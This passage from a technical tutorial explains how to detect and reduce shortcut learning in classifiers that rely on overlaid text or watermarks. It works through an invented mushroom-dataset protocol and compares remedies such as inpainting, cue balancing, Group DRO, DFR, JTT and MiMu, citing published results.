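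In other experiments, heatmaps did respond to what the model had learned. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of the training images of dogs, and to test images of ships. As the share grew, the model classified more of the ships as dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. Salience can't explain the increase, because the patch on the ships looked the same throughout. The watermark on the zebras likewise rose in rank as the model came to depend on it.

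*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both an image and a text as input. It measures the influence of each by editing the inputs, then compares the result with a reference group. Adding a hospital token to chest radiographs shifted the main influence from the text (71.7%) to the image (77.7%). The method flagged every image shortcut it was tested on and raised no false alarms at the stricter of two thresholds, but each test group had only 10 to 15 inputs before filtering.

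These studies compare different models, or compare a model with a reference. The text is equally salient on both sides of the comparison, so any difference is evidence about the models. The two classifiers' heatmaps of the horse pictures allow only a rough comparison, because they were computed with different LRP rules. Editing the tag gave conclusive evidence of whether a classifier relied on it.

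A developer who wants to use heatmaps can first test the method by planting a cue in the training images. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and trains a classifier at each level. It measures reliance as accuracy on clean validation images minus accuracy on images with the block at the training rate. If the heatmaps are reliable, the importance they assign to the real content should fall as accuracy on the clean images falls.

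### A protocol for a new dataset

In this example with invented numbers, a developer has 4,000 photographs of mushrooms, half poisonous and half edible, and a classifier that correctly labels 92% of 800 validation images.

1. Count the text by label. A text detector finds a website's name along the bottom of 900 poisonous mushrooms and 100 edible ones. Evidence that a shortcut is available: the shares differ clearly, here 45% and 5%.
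2. Train a small classifier on the bottom strip alone. It gets 74% right, compared with 58% for a strip of the same height from the top. Evidence that the strip contains a usable cue: it beats the other strip by a clear margin.
3. Split validation accuracy by label and text. The classifier gets 99% of poisonous mushrooms with text and 80% of those without, and 98% of edible ones without text but only 10 of the 20 with it. Evidence of possible reliance: accuracy falls in both groups where the text is absent or misleading. With only 20 images, the true figure for the last group could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.
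4. Paste the name onto 200 edible mushrooms that have no text and that the classifier gets right. The answer becomes "poisonous" for 70 of them. A plain smear of the same size and colour changes 8, and 4 mushrooms change in both tests. Evidence of a shortcut: the name changes more answers than the smear, by a margin that chance can't explain. Here the difference is 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 38. An interval from −2 to 3 would have meant that this text has little effect on such images.
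5. Erase the name from poisonous mushrooms, and erase an equal area elsewhere as a control. Evidence that correct answers also depend on the text: erasing the name turns clearly more of them into "edible". If step 4 was positive and this is not, the mushroom alone is enough when the two agree.
6. Repeat step 4 with random letters in the same layout, then with the real name in a new place and font. Evidence that the layout matters and the words don't: the random letters work about as well as the name, and the moved name works much less well.
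7. Run SpRAy on the classifier's heatmaps for each label. A group concentrated on the text is not evidence by itself, since text stands out anyway. But if another group is concentrated on a ruler beside the mushroom, the developer should go back to step 4 and paste in the ruler.

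## How to train a classifier that does not depend on the text

If the tests above show that the mushroom classifier relies on the website's name, its developer can change the training photographs so that the name no longer predicts the label, or keep the photographs and change how the network learns from them. Most of the methods below need images whose text predicts the wrong label. The developer can collect or make such images, or give more weight to the few already in the training set.

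### Erasing the text

If no training image contains text, the network can't learn to use it. The developer can crop out text near an edge and remove text elsewhere by inpainting, in which a program fills the area with plausible background.

Inpainting has to cover the images without text too. If the developer inpaints only the mushroom photographs that show the website's name, 45% of the poisonous class and 5% of the edible class will have an inpainted strip, and the classifier can learn to recognise the inpainting. Inpainting the bottom strip of all 4,000 photographs avoids this.

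Wang, Liu and Sun (2025), in *RobustSora*, measured how much such repairs affect detectors of AI-generated video. Commercial generators often put a visible watermark on their videos, so a detector can learn the watermark instead of the signs of generation. When they inpainted the watermarks, the detection rates of ten detectors fell by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. As a control, they tested six of the detectors on videos with the watermark left in place and an equal area inpainted elsewhere. Detection rates then fell by only 1.4 to 2.0 points. But these detectors had not trained on repaired videos. If repairs were common in only one class of the training set, a detector could learn to rely on them much more.

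Inpainting also needs to be checked, because a classifier can still infer the label from faint remnants of text if they survive mostly in one class. Wang and colleagues inspected every video by hand and had to redo 12.4% of them.

A classifier trained only on images without text may also respond unpredictably to captions after release. For a model like CLIP, which can already recognize text in images, a more direct fix is to switch off the parts that do so, as Dyslexify does.

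### Putting the same text on every class

The developer can also leave the text in and make it equally common in every class, so that *P*(*t* | *y*) is the same for all labels. In the mushroom collection, pasting the website's name onto 800 more photographs of edible mushrooms would put it on 900 of the 2,000 photographs in each class.

Pasting the name onto a random half of all the photographs is easier but doesn't remove the link between the name and poisonous mushrooms. The name would then be on 72.5% of the poisonous mushrooms and 52.5% of the edible ones. A photograph without the name would still be edible 63% of the time, as before.

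The pasted text also has to look like the original. If the website's name is grey and slightly blurred by compression, and the pasted copies are white and sharp, the classifier can tell them apart and keep using the grey text. It is safer to erase all the original text and then add new text, with words, fonts, sizes and positions drawn from the same range for every class.

#### A parallel from fake speech

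In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) tested this remedy on audio. Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to everything they produce, while recordings of real people usually have none. Müller and Debus added such a watermark to all the fake recordings in a training set, trained a detector on that set, and measured the detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it flags real speech.

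The error rate was 0.7% when the test fakes had the watermark, 31.2% when no recording had it, and 74.6% when only the real recordings had it. A detector trained without watermarks had error rates between 10.7% and 16.4% in the same three tests.

Müller and Debus then trained a detector on the original recordings plus a watermarked copy of each, so that half of each class had the watermark. On recordings without watermarks, its error rate was 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without watermarks. On two other collections, the error rate fell from 23.0% to 14.6% and from 27.4% to 17.4%. Adding a watermark to real speech changed the new detector's false alarm rate by less than one percentage point. The earlier detector had called 58% of watermarked recordings of real speech fake.

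This is good evidence that balancing a cue can remove a shortcut almost completely, but the conditions were favourable. Müller and Debus had clean versions of all the fakes, whereas every smiling face in the smile collection has HAPPY written on it. They also tested the repaired detector with the watermark they had used in training. A classifier trained with random captions in one font might still respond to captions in another.

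The problem also affects products. When Müller and Debus added the watermark to 100 real recordings, a commercial detector labeled 13 of them fake, up from 4. The vendor confirmed that its training data included many fakes with this watermark. Removing the watermark from fakes didn't stop the detector from identifying them, so it evidently used other cues as well.

#### Partly balanced text

Random watermarks also reduced the carton shortcut in ImageNet. Li and colleagues overlaid a watermark on random training pictures while retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50. Compared with retraining on the unaltered pictures, this shrank the IN-W Gap from −25.4 to −5.8 points and the Carton Gap from +30 to +14. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, at 76.3% compared with 76.4%. The carton pictures kept their original watermarks, so some of the link between watermarks and cartons remained,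 which may be why the Carton Gap didn't close.

Wang and colleagues had less success with their video detectors. They added generated videos without watermarks and real videos with fake watermarks, 30% of each, to the training data of the two best detectors. This recovered 3.4 to 3.8 points, or a little over 40% of the accuracy lost when watermarks were removed or faked. They attribute the remaining loss partly to traces of inpainting. A simpler explanation is that the watermark was still a useful cue. If all the original generated videos had one, a detector that used only the watermark would classify 70% to 77% of the new training set correctly, depending on what the 30% is a share of. In the speech experiment, the corresponding figure was 50%.

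### Adding conflict images

The developer can also photograph, search for or make conflict images, in which the text contradicts the label. A quick way to make one is to replace HAPPY with SAD on a smiling face and keep the label "smiling". Training on this image penalises the classifier for following the word, which training on an image without text does not do. If half the images with text in each class are conflict images, the text no longer predicts the label.

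If the new conflict images all come from one photographer who uses a grey background, that background can become a new shortcut, like the printed dates in the earlier D-BAT example. Swapping captions between existing photographs avoids this, provided the developer also edits some agreeing images in the same way, for example by erasing HAPPY and pasting it back.

### Giving the conflict images more weight

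If a collection already has a few conflict images, the developer can give them more weight in training. With 990 agreeing images and 10 conflict images, a classifier that follows only the text is wrong on just 1% of them, so ordinary training does little to correct it.

Suppose the text agrees with the label in 990 training images and conflicts with it in 10. Giving the two groups equal weight multiplies the loss on each conflicting image by 990 / 10 = 99, so the 10 images together count as much as the other 990. A classifier that follows the text then has a weighted error of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

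*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to balance classes, which also apply to groups. Upweighting multiplies the loss on the rare images, as above. Upsampling draws the rare images more often, which has the same effect on average. Subsetting discards images from the larger group; in this example, that leaves 10 of each kind.

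None of these creates new information. For estimating an average, the reweighted collection is only about as precise as 40 equally weighted images:

(990 × 1 + 10 × 99)² / (990 × 1² + 10 × 99²) ≈ 40.

A large network can also memorise the 10 conflict images and still rely on the text in all other images. Adding more varied conflict images therefore helps much more than increasing the weight on the same ones.

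#### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in 2019. It aims to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. For the smile classifier, it works like this:

1. Label every training image by expression and word, which gives four groups.
2. At each training step, calculate the average loss ℓ<sub>*g*</sub> for each group *g*.
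3. Multiply each group's weight *q<sub>g</sub>* by exp(*η*ℓ<sub>*g*</sub>), where *η* sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to lower the weighted loss Σ *q<sub>g</sub>*ℓ<sub>*g*</sub>.

For example, if two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2.1, one step with *η* = 0.1 changes their weights to 0.45 and 0.55. The second group keeps gaining weight until its loss is no longer the larger one.

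Group DRO needs group labels for all the training images, and for the validation images too, since the developer has to choose settings by worst-group accuracy. It can also fail if the network memorises the conflict images, because every group's training loss is then near zero and the group weights make little difference. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with early stopping or a stronger penalty on large parameters.

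#### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, need far fewer group labels. The last layer of a network combines the features that the earlier layers have computed into a score for each label. If those features describe both the words and the face, but the last layer gives the words too much weight, only the last layer needs fixing. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

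1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the full collection.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Make a small balanced set by keeping all the images in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others, preferably from images not used in the first step.
4. Train a new last layer on this set using logistic regression, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful features.

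Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps with ten random balanced sets and averaged the results. Only the images from which these sets are drawn need group labels.

To check that the earlier layers learn the intended cue, they trained a ResNet-50 on the ordinary version of Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even when the background always matched the bird type in training, worst-group accuracy was 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary ones.

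But that network had already learned about birds from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks on images of digits stacked above other pictures. When the digit and the lower picture were perfectly correlated in training, retraining the last layer worked well if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a vehicle. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, it worked well for vehicles too. So last-layer retraining can fix a network that has learned the picture's features but underuses them. It can't fix one that has barely learned those features, as can happen with gradient starvation.

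The table shows some of their results. Just Train Twice (JTT), another method in the comparison, doesn't need group labels for the training images. It trains one network, treats the training images that the network gets wrong as likely conflict images, and gives them more weight when training a second network. On CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the shortcut.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
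|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Mean accuracy is weighted by each group's share of the training set, so on Waterbirds it mostly reflects images whose background agrees with the bird. All three methods lowered it by 4 to 5 points on that dataset. We should expect some loss when a classifier stops using the background, because the background is a helpful cue on those images.

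### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

Images with a caption may also contain other shortcuts, such as a frame, a date or an unusual background. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test what happens when there are two shortcuts. Each image shows a car in the centre, an object on the right and a background. The classifier has to label the car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%.

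The table gives accuracy on the training mix, then the change in accuracy when the background, the object or both point to the wrong type. The last-layer ensemble comes from the same paper.

| Method | Shortcut labels used in training | Training mix | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
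| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DFR | background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR | both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Last-layer ensemble | none | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When Group DRO used only the background labels, the drop in accuracy from a wrong background shrank to 4.2 points, but the drop from a wrong object more than doubled. Balancing the backgrounds makes them useless as a cue, but the object still matches the car 95% of the time within every group, so it becomes the easiest cue left. A developer who balances the captions in a collection could likewise make the network rely more on the frames.

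JTT had a similar problem without any labels. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When Li and colleagues used the earlier network to find likely conflict images, JTT reduced reliance on the background and slightly increased reliance on the object. When they used the later network, JTT increased reliance on the background and reduced reliance on the object.

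#### The last-layer ensemble

The last-layer ensemble needs a list of the shortcuts, but it doesn't need labels showing which images contain them. For each shortcut, the developer chooses an edit that alters it, such as swapping backgrounds or adding random watermarks. The network has a separate last layer for each kind of edit and one for unedited images, all sharing the same earlier layers. A small classifier estimates which kind of edit a new image most resembles, and its estimates determine how much each last layer contributes to the prediction.

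On UrbanCars, this reduced the loss in accuracy to 5.9 points when both cues were wrong. The result is impressive, but UrbanCars suits the method because its images are separate pictures pasted together, so the cues are easier to swap than in a real photograph.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained an ensemble using edits for watermarks, texture and backgrounds. It had an IN-W Gap of −6.2 and a Carton Gap of +10, compared with −5.8 and +14 for random watermarks alone. The ensemble was therefore not clearly better against the watermark, but it also reduced reliance on texture and background. The texture edit alone raised the Carton Gap from +30 to +36, a difference of only three of the 50 carton pictures.

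#### MiMu

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to reduce several shortcuts without knowing what they are. They tested their method on ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. Each class got its own watermark, using words such as "Copyright" or "Private". The size, font, colour and position of the text varied, so a classifier could identify the class from the words but not reliably from their layout.

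MiMu trains two vision transformers. The first is trained with an extra penalty for confident wrong answers, because Zhao and colleagues associate shortcuts with overconfidence. The second learns from the labels and from the first one's probabilities. While training the second, MiMu hides random patches from its attention, about 10% in the best setting, so that it can't always focus on the same region. MiMu also keeps the second transformer's attention to the other patches close to the first's.

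The table compares MiMu with ordinary training of the same large transformer, which had already learned from a bigger version of ImageNet.

| Method | Matched validation set | Random backgrounds | Watermark from another class | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.0% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| MiMu, first network only | 97.5% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| MiMu | 97.8% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

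MiMu gained 6.8 points on images with the wrong watermark and lost almost nothing on the matched set. Most of the gain came from the first network, which did slightly better than the full method on the mismatched images. Penalising overconfidence therefore seems to matter more than hiding patches.

A second experiment, with 200 classes, used web addresses as watermarks. On artworks and other renditions with the wrong address, accuracy was 38.2% with ordinary training and 42.1% with MiMu. Without any address, it was 38.8% with ordinary training and 42.5% with MiMu. The wrong addresses lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by only 0.6 percentage points, so MiMu's gain has little to do with text.

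Zhao and colleagues conclude that watermarks are a weaker shortcut than backgrounds. That may be true of watermarks whose layout varies from image to image. The horse tag and the carton watermark are more consistent, and a network can learn them without telling words apart.

### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large, but those benchmarks have group labels and validation sets with many conflict images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* cites several independent benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

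Methods that have to guess which images are conflict images do especially poorly on watermarks. Li and colleagues tested four of these methods on ImageNet, including JTT. Their IN-W Gaps ranged from −26.2 to −33.5, all worse than the −25.4 of ordinary training. On Zhao and colleagues' images with the wrong watermark, the same four methods came within 0.6 points of ordinary training.

Earlier work found that retraining the last layer helped even when the retraining images were as unbalanced as the original ones, and called this a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues dispute this, having found no improvement over ordinary training when the two sets really had the same group balance. A better-balanced retraining set produced large gains, and a worse-balanced one made results worse.

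Automatic feature reweighting seems to work without group labels because it balances the groups indirectly. It retrains the last layer on held-out images, with weights proportional to exp(−*γp̂*), where *p̂* is the probability that the original network gave to the image's label. If *γ* = 4 and the labels are equally common, a conflict image with *p̂* = 0.02 gets about 47 times the weight of an agreeing image with *p̂* = 0.98. A mislabelled agreeing image would get the same large weight as the conflict image.

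This suggests that the choice of images matters more than the algorithm. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, report that ordinary training on a well-chosen subset, sometimes only 10% of the data, beats the leading specialised methods. Their way of choosing the subset doesn't require known groups. They also warn that common scores for choosing informative images depend largely on the shortcut, so a developer who uses such a score to find "hard" images may not get images with difficult faces.

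The reproducibility study ran its own comparison of five methods, with little data and very strong shortcuts. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training set, was the most consistent and the only one that didn't need group labels. It generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, but the study applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, so the comparison doesn't directly test using Group DRO from the start.

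Even methods that train without group labels usually need them to select the final model. According to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), all the methods in its comparison rely on group information for this step. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also use them in training.

### Comparing the remedies

The third column gives the change in accuracy on images like those used in training. Except in the ImageNet result, most of these are agreeing images. The figures come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide to how much accuracy each method loses.

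| Remedy | What the developer needs | Change in accuracy | If the shortcut is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase text from all classes | The location of the text | Depends on how much of the picture the repair covers | Doesn't help, unless erasing all text happens to remove it |
| Add the same text to all classes | Examples of the text | −0.1 points (ImageNet) | Doesn't help |
| Add conflict images | New or edited images with correct labels | Depends on how many images and how varied | Helps only if the new images happen to break the link |
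| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation images | −4.6 points (Waterbirds) | Can strengthen it |
| DFR | Group labels for a small set with enough conflict images | −3.9 points (Waterbirds) | Can strengthen it |
| JTT | Group labels for validation images | −4.8 points (Waterbirds) | May find it, but can strengthen another |
| Last-layer ensemble | A list of shortcuts and an edit for each | −0.9 points (UrbanCars) | Has no edit for it |
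| MiMu | No shortcut labels for training | −0.1 points (ImageNet-9) | May reduce it, with modest gains so far |

If the developer knows about the text, changing the data is usually the better first step. This takes a text detector and some careful editing, and the speech experiment suggests that fully balancing the data can remove nearly all of the effect. If the network is already trained, DFR is easy to add because it takes only minutes and a small balanced set.

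If the overlaid text matches the label in every labelled training image, the developer must either swap captions to make conflict images, where the text and label disagree, or use DivDis or ACE, provided that some of the unlabelled images are conflict images.
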